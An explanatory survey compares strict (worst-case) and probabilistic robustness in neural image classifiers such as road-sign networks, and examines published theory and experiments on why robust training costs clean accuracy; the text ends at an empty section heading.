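# Robustness to every nearby input or to most: accuracy costs and the case for probabilistic robustness under sensor noise

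## Neighbourhoods, perturbations and two standards of robustness

In machine learning, robustness is a trained model's ability to keep giving correct answers when its inputs change slightly. Researchers who study neural networks for images use two versions of this requirement. Strict robustness, also called complete, deterministic, worst-case or adversarial robustness, requires the correct answer on every input close to a given one. Probabilistic robustness requires it on nearly all of them when the disturbance is random. The strict version suits settings where an attacker will search for any change that causes an error, but networks trained to meet it usually lose some accuracy on undisturbed inputs. Supporters of the probabilistic version hold that it is enough where disturbances come from a sensor, because sensor noise is not chosen to cause errors.

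### A road-sign classifier

In *Benchmarking Local Robustness of High-Accuracy Binary Neural Networks*, Postovan and Erașcu (2023) study networks that identify road signs in pictures from a car's camera and are compact enough for devices with little computing power. Their most accurate network takes a colour image of 64 × 64 pixels and assigns it to one of 43 kinds of sign. It classifies 96.45% of German test images correctly.

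The network receives the image as a list of 12,288 numbers, three for each pixel, which give the strength of red, green and blue. The network is a classifier, a function h that assigns a label h(x) to each input x. It computes a score for every class and outputs the class with the highest. The classification is correct when h(x) = y, where y is the true label.

A perturbation, written δ, is a change added to the input, so that the network receives x + δ instead of x. Its size depends on the norm, the rule that reduces the 12,288 separate changes to a single number. Postovan and Erașcu use the largest change to any one number in the input. The other common choice is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A perturbation of a given Euclidean length can make large changes to a few numbers or small changes to many. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified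 Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that a perturbation of length 1, with pixel values running from 0 to 1, can change one pixel by the full 255 grey levels or a thousand pixels by 8 levels each.

The neighbourhood of x is the set of all inputs within a stated distance ε of it. Suppose the norm is the largest change to any single number and ε is 8 grey levels out of 255, a common setting for small colour images. Each of the 12,288 numbers can then take up to 17 values, because it can stay the same or move up to 8 steps in either direction. The neighbourhood of one photograph of a stop sign therefore holds up to 17^12,288 images, a number about 15,000 digits long, which is far too many to test one by one.

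An adversarial example is a misclassified input in the neighbourhood of a correctly classified image. The term comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which reported that an imperceptible, non-random perturbation could arbitrarily change a network's prediction. These perturbations came from a search, so their existence alone does not show how often a random perturbation would have the same effect.

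Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, separate three meanings of the term. Some authors compare the prediction at the perturbed input with the prediction at x, some with the true label of x, and some with the true label of the perturbed input. Under the first meaning, a network that classifies every sign as a speed limit is perfectly robust. The third requires a true label for each perturbed input, which usually nobody can supply. Wang and colleagues use the true label of x, which works as long as ε is too small to turn one sign into another.

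### The two standards side by side

Fix an input x with true label y. The two standards are then:

- **Strict robustness:** h(x + δ) = y for every δ of size at most ε.
- **Probabilistic robustness:** P[h(x + δ) = y] ≥ 1 − ρ, for δ drawn at random from a distribution D.

The probability in the second formula is the network's probabilistic robustness (PR) at x. D is the perturbation distribution, such as the uniform distribution over the neighbourhood, and the tolerance ρ is the largest probability of failure that still counts as robust. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) writes both standards as ways of counting errors. The strict standard counts x as an error if any δ in the neighbourhood causes a failure, while the probabilistic standard does so only if the probability of failure exceeds ρ.

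*Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) sets out several forms of the strict question: whether an adversarial example exists, how large ε can grow before one appears, and which perturbation produces the highest loss (the penalty that training tries to reduce). Each answer depends only on the worst point. PR is instead the proportion of perturbed inputs that the network would classify correctly if one kept drawing perturbations forever.

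If D produces only perturbations inside the neighbourhood, strict robustness guarantees a PR of 1. A Gaussian distribution gives no such guarantee, because it has no outer limit and, whatever ε is chosen, sometimes produces a larger δ. Nor does a PR of 1 guarantee strict robustness. Anderson and Sojoudi (2020), in *Data-Driven Assessment of Deep Neural Networks with Random Input Uncertainty*, treat the deterministic standard as the zero-tolerance case of the probabilistic one, but Robey and colleagues point out that failing inputs can exist and yet have probability zero, as a single isolated point does under a uniform distribution.

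For a network whose scores vary continuously with the input, being correct on every nearby input is nearly equivalent to being correct with probability one. If a wrong class scores strictly higher than the correct one at some point, it also does so in a small region around that point, and that region has positive probability. In practice, however, that probability can be too small for sampling to detect. A failing region half as wide as the neighbourhood in each of 12,288 directions fills only 2^−12,288 of the neighbourhood's volume. No feasible amount of random sampling would find it, although an attack that follows the slope of the loss may.

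### Scores for a whole test set

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that the network classifies correctly. Strict robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly throughout their neighbourhoods, which is hard to measure exactly. Attacks give an upper estimate because they can fail to find an adversarial example that exists. Certified accuracy, the share of inputs for which a proof rules out adversarial examples, is a lower estimate because a proof method can be inconclusive.

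The results of an annual competition give an idea of how much work it takes to verify a neural network. Each task consists of a network, a property to check and a time limit. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a scoring system in which a tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gets nothing for giving up and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The 2023 round included 45 tasks built from Postovan and Erașcu's road-sign networks, with a limit of eight minutes each. Only four of the seven tools could handle any of these tasks. The most productive tool answered 39 and was penalised on three.

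Researchers generally use two scores for probabilistic robustness. Mean accuracy under noise is the average PR over the test inputs. Robey and colleagues estimate it by drawing 100 random perturbations for each image and counting how many the network classifies correctly. Quantile accuracy, written ProbAcc(ρ), is the share of test inputs whose PR is at least 1 − ρ.

Three signs are enough to pull all these scores apart. Suppose the network classifies each of them correctly when there is no perturbation.

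| Sign | PR | Any failing input in the neighbourhood? | Counts towards ProbAcc(0.01)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | No | Yes |
| Give way | 0.995 | Yes | Yes |
| Speed limit | 0.90 | Yes | No |

Clean accuracy is 1. The mean PR is (1 + 0.995 + 0.90) / 3 = 0.965. ProbAcc(0.01) is two thirds, because two signs reach 0.99. Strict robust accuracy is one third, because only the stop sign has no failing input. The two standards differ on the give-way sign. The network gets it wrong once in 200 random draws, so it passes at ρ = 0.01 but fails the strict standard. ProbAcc also depends on the choice of ρ. At 0.1 all three signs pass, and at 0.001 ProbAcc falls to one third, the same as strict robust accuracy.

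Mean PR does not show how many inputs meet the ProbAcc threshold. Three signs with a PR of 0.965 each would have the same mean as the signs in the table, but their ProbAcc(0.01) would be zero. Strict robust accuracy leaves out how the network behaves on inputs that fail it. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a network that diagnoses disease from medical scans. It is strictly robust on 80% of scans but often wrong under random noise on the other 20%. They would prefer a network that withstands 95% of random perturbations overall, even if it is strictly robust on far fewer scans. If noise flips half the diagnoses in that 20%, the first network's mean accuracy is 90%. The example shows that higher strict robust accuracy need not mean fewer errors under noise, but it is not evidence about real networks, because Wang and colleagues assume the frequent failures.

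Published PR figures follow two conventions, so they are not always directly comparable. Suppose the table had a fourth sign that the network misclassifies with or without noise, so that its PR is 0. Robey and colleagues count every test input, so the mean would fall to 0.724 and ProbAcc(0.01) to one half. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, a benchmark of training methods, count only the inputs that the network classifies correctly without noise, which would leave the scores at 0.965 and two thirds. They rightly argue that being "robustly wrong" is not robustness, but a formula that compares predictions with the true label already gives such an input a zero, and leaving it out raises the score. One ordinarily trained network in PRBench has a clean accuracy of 94.85% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and a ProbAcc(0.1) of 95.04%. Multiplying the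 two shows that roughly 90% of all test images are classified correctly without noise and also meet the ProbAcc(0.1) threshold.

### Training towards each standard

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to lower the loss on the training images. Adversarial training adds a search inside each step. An attack algorithm starts from a training image and moves it repeatedly in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, keeping it inside the neighbourhood. The training procedure then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the image that the attack has reached. In symbols, with θ for the weights and L for the loss, the aim is to choose θ so as to minimise the average over training examples of

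max L(x + δ, y; θ), taken over all δ of size at most ε.

The attack may miss the true maximum, so the loss it finds is only a lower bound on the worst loss, and the trained network has no proof of robustness.

Certified training replaces the attack with a calculation that passes the whole neighbourhood through the network layer by layer, keeping at each layer an outer estimate of all the values that could occur there. This gives an upper bound on the worst loss, and training lowers that bound. If the calculation shows the correct class ahead everywhere in the neighbourhood, it proves strict robustness. The drawback is that outer estimates include combinations of values that no actual perturbation produces, and the network has to be trained against those as well.

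The simplest method aimed at random disturbances is noise augmentation, or training on images with random perturbations added. Wang and colleagues found that one newly drawn perturbation per image is often enough, which requires no more computation than ordinary training.

### Randomised smoothing is something else

Randomised smoothing also adds random noise to images, and it is easy to take it for a form of probabilistic robustness. Cohen and colleagues start from an ordinary network h and build a new classifier g out of it. For an image x, g returns the class that h is most likely to output when Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ falls on x. In practice a program estimates this by running h on many noisy copies and taking the most frequent answer. Let p_A be the probability of the top class and p_B that of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues prove that g gives the same answer for every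 perturbation of Euclidean length below

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R comes to about 0.64.

This is a worst-case guarantee, so it holds even when an attacker chooses the perturbation. The noise is used to construct g and need not resemble real camera noise. Probabilistic robustness instead assesses h itself, and the noise represents the actual disturbance. When the top class is correct, p_A is the PR of h under Gaussian noise. But a p_A of 0.6 and a p_B of 0.4 are enough to give g a guaranteed radius of about 0.13 at the same σ, even though h misclassifies four in ten noisy images.

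A certificate from randomised smoothing comes with a confidence level, say 99.9%, because the program has to estimate p_A from samples. The remaining 0.1% refers to the chance that the estimate is off, not to a share of perturbations that are allowed to fail.

### Where the probabilistic notion came from

Engineers accepted guarantees that hold "with high probability" long before researchers sought them for neural networks. Robey and colleagues trace the idea to control theory and to operations research in the 1950s, where planners began to require that a constraint hold with a stated probability instead of always. The motives in control theory were much the same as those that came later for neural networks. *Sample Reuse Techniques of Randomized Algorithms for Control under Uncertainty* (2008) gives two, that worst-case design is conservative and that it is computationally hard. It also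 reports a common objection that probabilistic design may be more dangerous because it openly allows violations.

The first statements of probabilistic robustness (PR) for neural networks date from late 2018. In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) object to treating robustness as a yes-or-no matter, because a single counterexample makes the answer no, whether failures are common or extremely rare. If there are no counterexamples, proving it for a large network can take an impractical amount of computation. Their example is a network that classifies objects in the path of an autonomous vehicle. It will almost certainly not be perfectly robust, and its manufacturer must still decide whether to deploy it. They therefore propose measuring the probability of drawing an input on which the network violates the required property.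 The definition has hardly changed since. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) defines PR as one minus this probability.

Webb and colleagues also assert that most applications have some acceptable level of risk, so a failure probability below a threshold is sufficient. This claim is separate from their criticism of the yes-or-no question, because someone can agree that a probability is more informative than a bare "no" and still deny that a low probability of failure makes a vehicle fit for the road.

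Weng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *PROVEN*, came to probabilistic robustness from work on proving strict robustness. They consider worst-case analysis too conservative when something is known about the noise distribution, and they mention noise from rounding, preprocessing and the surroundings. Their method reuses the bounds that a worst-case proof already computes. Allowing a failure probability of 0.01%, they could certify an ε up to 78.9% larger than the worst-case one on small networks and up to 32.8% larger on large ones.

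A few months later, Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019) argued in *Robustness of Neural Networks* that the strict standard, applied around a single input, can be both too strong and too weak. It can be too strong when there is no attacker, because not all nearby inputs are equally likely and a failure on a very unlikely one may be acceptable. It can be too weak because it covers only the inputs that someone has thought to check. Extending it to the whole input space does not help, and they expect most real networks to violate that global version. In fact, if any two images within distance ε must receive the same label, only a network that gives every image the same label complies, because a chain of such small steps connects any two images.

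Their own remedy is also global, and it differs from PR at an input. They draw two inputs independently from the distribution of real inputs and keep the pair if the two are close together. They then require that, with probability at least 1 − ρ, the distance between the network's outputs be at most a fixed multiple of the distance between the inputs. This condition doesn't use true labels. It is also hard to test for photographs, since two independent pictures of road signs will hardly ever be within a few grey levels of each other at every pixel. Wang and colleagues use a simpler global measure, the probability of error when both the input and its perturbation are random. This equals one minus the mean accuracy under noise over the whole input distribution. Webb and colleagues allow any input distribution. In their aircraft collision-avoidance example it covers a range of flight situations,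 but for images they place it around one picture at a time, so their measure is local there.

In *Checking Probabilistic Properties of Neural Networks via Symbolic Methods and Sampling*, Mangal, Nori and Orso give a further reason for stating requirements as probabilities. They argue that training is itself random, so a trained network is very unlikely to behave correctly on every input. This is a good reason to expect failures, but whether the failures are tolerable depends on which inputs cause them and how often a real camera would produce those inputs.

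## Why correctness throughout a neighbourhood can cost accuracy

Researchers have proposed four explanations for why networks trained for strict robustness usually lose clean accuracy: the requirement rules out features that are informative but easy to disturb, the classes overlap, the training set is too small, or the true label changes inside the neighbourhood. Which explanation is right matters because more training images would fix a shortage of data but not an overlap between classes. For common image sets, the evidence is clearest for a shortage of data, which seems to account for roughly half of the loss in one experiment on CIFAR-10. Fragile features may explain some of the rest. Overlap and label changes probably matter much less at the small radii researchers usually choose.

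### Informative features that are easy to disturb

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a simple mathematical model in which the cost is unavoidable. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d + 1 features:

- The strong feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Take p = 0.95.
- Each of the d weak features follows a bell curve with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is a small number.

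Let d be 10,000 and η be 3/√d, which is 0.03. A single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its mean is three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, and the average has the wrong sign just 0.13% of the time. A classifier that uses this average is far more accurate than one that uses the strong feature, which is wrong 5% of the time.

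Suppose an attacker may change every feature by up to ε = 2η = 0.06. Subtracting 2ηy from each weak feature moves its mean from ηy to −ηy. The average is then centred three standard deviations on the wrong side of zero, and the classifier is right only 0.13% of the time. Each change is small compared with the feature's natural spread of 1, but all 10,000 changes shift the average in the same direction, whereas natural variation mostly cancels out. Independent random perturbations drawn uniformly from −0.06 to 0.06 would also mostly cancel out, typically moving the average by about 0.0003 and hardly changing accuracy.

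The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 cannot reverse its sign. A classifier that uses only this feature is right 95% of the time, with or without an attacker. In this model, strict robustness lowers clean accuracy by almost five percentage points.

A compromise between the two classifiers does not avoid the cost. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with clean error e has a strict robust accuracy of at most

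p · e / (1 − p).

When p = 0.95, strict robust accuracy is at most 19e, where e is the clean error rate. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore has at most 19% strict robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy has at most 76%. At 95% clean accuracy the bound is 95%, which a classifier using only the strong feature achieves.

In the proof, the attack gives the weak features of one class exactly the distribution they have in the other. An attacked example whose strong feature is correct therefore looks just like an undisturbed example of the opposite class whose strong feature is wrong, and the classifier can get the first right only by getting the second wrong. These lookalikes make up 5% of undisturbed examples. If the classifier's error on undisturbed examples is 1%, it is wrong on at most a fifth of the lookalikes, so it is right on at most a fifth of the attacked examples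 whose strong feature is correct. Since 95% of examples have a correct strong feature, accuracy under attack is at most 0.95 × 0.2 = 19%. Making the errors on other undisturbed examples instead would allow less accuracy under attack.

More data would not help, because the bound holds even for a classifier built with full knowledge of the distribution. Tsipras and colleagues also prove that minimising the worst loss in this model makes a linear classifier give the weak features no weight. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training* extends this result beyond normally distributed features. It shows that the classifier ignores the fragile features whenever neither it nor the attacker can gain by changing strategy. However, alternating between attack and training, as is usual, may never reach such a point.

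Real images contain features of this kind. Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 5s from 7s. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels only weakly correlated with the label, while adversarial training gave none to pixels below a certain correlation. When they applied ordinary training to only the most informative pixels and then added less informative ones, clean accuracy rose and robustness fell.

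Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are not Bugs, they are Features*, looked for the same effect in deep networks. They perturbed each training image slightly so that a network would assign it to a different class, then relabelled it with that class. The new labels looked wrong to people, yet a fresh network trained on these images achieved good accuracy on ordinary test images, so the perturbations must have carried real information about the classes. The experiment shows that networks can use fragile features, but not that they need them for high accuracy. The mathematical model was built with only one sturdy feature, which is wrong 5% of the time, so a classifier in that model cannot exceed 95% accuracy without using fragile features.

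### Overlapping classes

Some inputs have no certain label. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, give the example of a photograph that looks like a cat but could show a dog from behind. If the most likely class for an input has probability 0.8, even the best possible classifier is wrong on such inputs 20% of the time. The Bayes error is the average of this unavoidable error over all inputs.

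Strict robustness requires each example's label to apply throughout its neighbourhood. Zhang and Sun treat this as blurring the classes, replacing the distribution of x with that of x + δ, where δ is uniform over the neighbourhood. Blurring makes nearby classes overlap more, and Zhang and Sun prove that it never lowers the Bayes error. On two artificial two-dimensional datasets, with ε = 0.15, blurring raised the Bayes error from 8.54% to 9.24% and from 5.39% to 9.66%. The rise was larger for the dataset whose class densities changed more sharply.

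The Bayes error of the blurred classes is also the lowest average error that any classifier can achieve under uniform random noise. Under strict robustness, a classifier must be correct on every input in the neighbourhood, so its error can't be lower than this. Overlap therefore limits accuracy under both standards, though more under the strict one.

Strict robust accuracy can be limited without any loss of clean accuracy, which falls only when the strict requirement moves the classifier's boundary. For example, if two classes on a line follow bell curves centred three standard deviations to either side of zero, a classifier that divides them at zero has a clean error of 0.13%. If perturbations can be as large as one standard deviation, its strict error is 2.3%, but zero is still the best place to divide the classes, so clean accuracy does not fall. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in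 *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, analyse bell-shaped classes in many dimensions and find that the best classifier can change with ε. They trace the use of fragile features to a mismatch between the norm that limits the perturbation and the shape of the classes.

Bhagoji and colleagues also give a limit for any two equally common classes. If the neighbourhoods of a cat picture and a dog picture share a point, a classifier can be strictly robust on at most one of the two, because it has to give the shared point a single label. Suppose we can form ten such pairs from 100 cat pictures and 100 dog pictures without using any picture twice. Every classifier then fails on at least ten of the 200 pictures, or 5%. Bhagoji and colleagues prove that the largest possible set of pairs gives exactly the lowest strict error that any classifier can achieve. *Classifier-independent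 Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2020) uses the same branch of mathematics to derive limits that depend only on the geometry of the classes.

Zhang and Sun calculate that certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 cannot exceed 67.49% when each pixel value may change by up to 2/255. Certified training had raised it from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% by 2023. The 2023 figure is 4.65 percentage points below the maximum, which suggests that the method was nearing a natural limit.

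However, the ceiling is much less certain than the principle behind it, because calculating it requires the full distribution of each class, which nobody knows. Zhang and Sun used kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump around each known image and adds the bumps together. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers and there are only 5,000 training images per class, so nearly all of the space between images is empty. The estimated overlap between classes in that space depends heavily on the width of the bumps.

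Their formula can also overstate the unavoidable error because it counts the perturbation twice. It blurs the classes, then counts a blurred input as a failure if the other blurred class comes within ε of it. Suppose one class is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the other from 1.5 to 2.5, with ε = 0.2. A boundary at 1.25 is strictly robust for every example, because perturbations take the first class no higher than 1.2 and the second no lower than 1.3, but the formula puts the ceiling on robust accuracy at 98.75%.

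The results of adversarial training don't fit the ceiling well either. The ceiling should apply to strict robust accuracy however it is measured, yet a CIFAR-10 network that Tsipras and colleagues trained kept 69.92% accuracy under attack at the same radius. Attacks can miss adversarial examples, so this doesn't disprove the ceiling. But it raises the possibility that certified training stalled at around 60% because of the overly cautious outer estimates its proofs depend on, rather than the ceiling.

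### How far apart the classes are

The main objection to both explanations is that the classes in common image sets are not close together. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the distance from each training image to the nearest one with a different label in MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10, SVHN (house numbers from street photographs) and Restricted ImageNet (a selection of larger photographs). They defined distance as the largest difference in any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

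| Image set | Usual ε | Smallest distance between classes | Distance divided by ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 7.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 6.8 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 3.0 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 36 |

Two neighbourhoods can't overlap if their centres are more than 2ε apart, and every dataset meets this condition, though Yang and colleagues had to remove a handful of duplicates and very noisy images, including three of the 73,257 in SVHN. Distances from test images to training images of other classes were slightly larger still.

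Yang and colleagues prove that a classifier can have full clean accuracy and be robust to every perturbation smaller than r if any two possible inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart. Their classifier chooses the class that contains the nearest possible input. A perturbation smaller than r leaves an input less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so the answer stays correct. They conclude that the trade-off between robustness and accuracy comes from current training methods and is not inherent in image classification.

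The ceiling of 67.49% conflicts directly with the distance between CIFAR-10 classes, which is at least 27 times the radius of 2/255 (about 0.008). Yang and colleagues also report that the pairing method of Bhagoji and colleagues gives a lowest possible error of zero on standard image sets at typical radii. The overlap behind the ceiling must therefore come from the bumps that Zhang and Sun placed around the images.

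Zhang and Sun reply that taking or compressing a photograph destroys information, so some uncertainty always remains. They point out that people who relabelled CIFAR-10 disagreed about more than a third of the images. This is a good reason not to treat every label as certain, but ambiguous pictures also reduce clean accuracy. Zhang and Sun estimate that the ordinary Bayes error of their two real image sets is between 3.1% and 5.2%. Changes of two grey levels would have to make far more pictures ambiguous to produce an unavoidable error of over 32%.

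People can hardly see changes that small. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) argue in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* that humans are therefore already accurate and robust classifiers. People classify far more than two thirds of CIFAR-10 correctly, and a perturbation they cannot see won't change their answers. Overlap does limit strict robustness, but 67.49% is not a believable limit for CIFAR-10.

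The objection is weaker against fragile features. Yang and colleagues note that the classes in the model of Tsipras and colleagues are not separated, because bell curves extend forever. They add that the bound applies only when ε is at least 2η, the distance between the class means for each weak feature, while the usual ε for images is much smaller than the distance between classes. But a sample from that model would easily pass the test in the table, even though no classifier for the model can be both strictly robust and 99% accurate. Two examples with opposite labels differ in all of their weak features, and with 10,000 such features the largest difference is practically never small. In a sample of 50,000 examples, the closest such pair would be more than 4 apart, which is about 70 times the ε of 0.06.

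Distances between sampled images therefore cannot show that the underlying classes are separated. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not guarantee perfect accuracy on the full distribution, but argue that close pairs must be rare because the test sets contain none. Test sets drawn from the model of Tsipras and colleagues would also contain none, yet that model still has the trade-off. The measurements do establish that some classifier is strictly robust on all the images in these sets, apart from the few exclusions, and Yang and colleagues built networks with high accuracy and robustness on some of the sets as a proof of concept. But a strictly robust classifier exists for any finite collection of distinct images if the radius is small enough, even if the labels are random.

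Human vision is better evidence, because people can also classify pictures they have never seen. Tsipras and colleagues answer that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because networks use fragile features that people ignore. If so, a strictly robust classifier could match human accuracy but might miss the last few points of accuracy that ordinary networks gain from these features. Measuring distances between images cannot settle whether networks need fragile features to gain those points.

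### Too few training images

Even if an accurate and strictly robust classifier exists, there may be too few training images to find it. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues show this in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), using two bell-shaped classes in d dimensions, centred on μ and −μ. Each coordinate of μ has a size of about 1, and the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation σ of about d^(1/4), up to a constant factor. With 10,000 dimensions, d^(1/4) is 10, so the noise can be several times larger than the signal.

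A single labelled example is enough for high clean accuracy. The learner multiplies the example by its label to get a vector w, which equals μ plus noise. To classify a new input x, it adds the products wᵢxᵢ and takes the sign of the total. The signal contributes about d to this total, while the noise mostly cancels. If the constant in σ is small enough, the classifier is right 99% of the time.

An attacker can stop the noise from cancelling. Moving each coordinate of x by ε in the harmful direction changes the total by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the wᵢ. Most of w is noise, so this change is about εdσ, which exceeds the signal d when ε is greater than 1/σ. Averaging n labelled examples divides the noise in w by √n, which reduces the effect of the attack to about εdσ/√n. The signal is larger again once n exceeds ε²σ², or about ε²√d.

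Schmidt and colleagues prove that no learning algorithm can do much better. With fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, every algorithm has a strict error of nearly 50%, about the same as always giving the same answer. For a fixed ε, the data needed therefore grows roughly with the square root of the number of dimensions, even though one example is enough for clean accuracy. A good classifier does exist here, since anyone who knew μ could write it down.

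The extra data needed for strict robustness depends on the task's structure. In a second model, every feature is either +1 or −1, similar to MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or white. A classifier can remove any small perturbation by first rounding each feature to the closer value, so strict robustness needs no more examples than clean accuracy. This may be why strict robustness is much easier on MNIST than on colour photographs.

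Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 shows the signs of overfitting expected from a data shortage. Schmidt and colleagues trained a network that classified nearly all of the training images correctly under attack but only 47% of the test images. Yang and colleagues found that clean accuracy was 16 points lower on test images than on training images after adversarial training, compared with 6 points after ordinary training. They also tried dropout, a common remedy for overfitting that switches off random parts of a network during training. With one robust training method, it raised clean accuracy from 91.85% to 94.10% on SVHN but by less than a point on CIFAR-10.

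The model of Schmidt and colleagues explains why strict robust accuracy is low, but not why clean accuracy falls. Raghunathan and colleagues show with a small example that training on perturbed images can lower clean accuracy even when the images are correctly labelled. In the example, a quantity depends on three inputs with true weights (1, 0, θ), and the learner chooses the smallest weights that fit its data.

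1. The only training point is (0, 0, 1). The learner finds θ and sets the other two weights to 0, so its weights are (0, 0, θ). Only the first is wrong, by 1.
2. The learner now receives a second point, (1, 1, 0), with its correct value of 1. The smallest weights that fit both points are (0.5, 0.5, θ). The first weight is now wrong by only 0.5, but the second, which was right, is also wrong by 0.5.

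Whether this is an improvement depends on the test inputs. If the second input has ten times the variance of the first, the mean squared error rises from 1 to 0.25 × (1 + 10) = 2.75 units. The extra point was correct, but with so little data, fitting it produced the wrong weights. With enough varied points, the learner would recover the true weights and the extra error would disappear. Raghunathan and colleagues found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10, where adversarial training reduced clean accuracy by less as they added labelled images.

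Much of the extra data need not have labels. In robust self-training, an ordinarily trained network first labels a large collection of unlabelled images, and a second network then trains for robustness on these and the original labelled images. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, prove that unlabelled examples can make up for the shortage of labelled ones in the model of Schmidt and colleagues. This makes sense because a learner can check whether a prediction stays the same under perturbation without knowing whether it is right. On SVHN, adding 531,000 images without their labels raised strict robust accuracy by 4 to 10 points, and restoring the labels added at most one more point. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports that unlabelled CIFAR-10 images gave over 95% of the improvement expected from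 the same number of labelled images.

Raghunathan and colleagues measured how much clean accuracy this recovers by adding 500,000 unlabelled images to CIFAR-10 and training for robustness at ε = 8/255. The extra images raised clean accuracy after adversarial training from 87.3% to 91.8%, and accuracy under attack from 45.8% to 58.5%. Ordinary training without the extra images reached a clean accuracy of 95.2%, so the loss from adversarial training fell from 7.9 points to 3.4. A fairer comparison also gives the extra images to the ordinary network, which then reaches 96.4%, leaving a loss of 4.6 points. By either measure, the extra data removed roughly half of the loss.

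Still more data may not remove the rest of the gap. Tsipras and colleagues found that with very few training images, adversarial training can raise clean accuracy, particularly on MNIST, and that the loss appears only as the training set grows. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap Between Adversarially Robust and Standard Models* (2020) argues that the gap can widen with more data. A theoretical study by Min and colleagues, as summarised by Raghunathan and colleagues, could reconcile these findings. It found that for small perturbations, the gap first grows with the amount of data and then shrinks to zero. The gap on CIFAR-10 may already be shrinking, but the experiments don't show whether it would reach zero.

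Whether robust training lowers clean accuracy depends on which perturbations the network has to withstand. When Raghunathan and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks to withstand rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with small shifts, clean accuracy rose slightly, from 94.6% to about 95%. Adding the unlabelled images raised it to 95.8%.

### When the true label changes

If a neighbourhood is so large that the true label changes inside it, a network that meets the strict standard must give wrong answers. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr et al., 2020) distinguishes two ways to fail. A network is too sensitive if its answer changes when the true label has not, and too invariant if its answer stays the same when the true label has changed. Strict training penalises only excessive sensitivity, and over a large neighbourhood it can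 encourage excessive invariance.

At the usual radii, this problem seems to affect only a minority of cases. *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* (Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) examined counterexamples from a leading verification program to see whether the network's answer was really wrong. A group of other networks first classified each picture, and any label on which about 30% of them agreed was accepted. By this test, the supposedly wrong answer was acceptable in 6.9% of cases for one MNIST network at ε = 0.03, and in 1.95% for one CIFAR-10 network at the same radius.

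The researchers then inspected the same pictures themselves and found more false alarms than the group had. Their counts add up to 79 false alarms among 695 counterexamples for MNIST (11.4%, although they report 12.86%) and 35 among 615 for CIFAR-10 (5.7%). Roughly nine in ten of the MNIST counterexamples were therefore genuine errors, as were an even larger share of the CIFAR-10 ones.

Even the false alarms may have little to do with the perturbation. A change of 0.03 is about eight grey levels, which is hardly enough to turn a clear 0 into a 6. Afzal and colleagues suggest that many MNIST digits already resemble more than one number. In those cases, the false alarms come from requiring a single label for an ambiguous picture, and shrinking the neighbourhood would not prevent them. When the researchers accepted any label that was plausible for the original picture according to the group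 of networks, the share of false alarms on MNIST fell to 3.22%.

Tsipras and colleagues used a larger neighbourhood to make visible changes to CIFAR-10 images, letting each pixel value move by 0.125, four times the usual 8/255. They note, however, that perturbations this large can change the true class, which would make training against them impossible. Yang and colleagues' measurements support this. The closest CIFAR-10 images with different labels are 0.212 apart, so their neighbourhoods overlap once ε exceeds 0.106. According to Raghunathan and colleagues, Min and colleagues prove that when perturbations are large enough to change the correct answer, the trade-off remains even with unlimited data.

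## How much accuracy trained networks lose

On CIFAR-10, the best adversarially trained networks now come within one to four percentage points of the clean accuracy of ordinary networks, depending on the comparison. They withstand attacks on at most about 74% of test images when each pixel value may change by up to 8/255. Training for provable robustness lowers clean accuracy much more, to about 80% at a radius of 2/255 and about 55% at 8/255. A network can be more robust than anyone has managed to prove, so a low score does not always mean that it has lost robustness. It can also be less robust than tests with weak attacks suggest.

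### Adversarially trained networks

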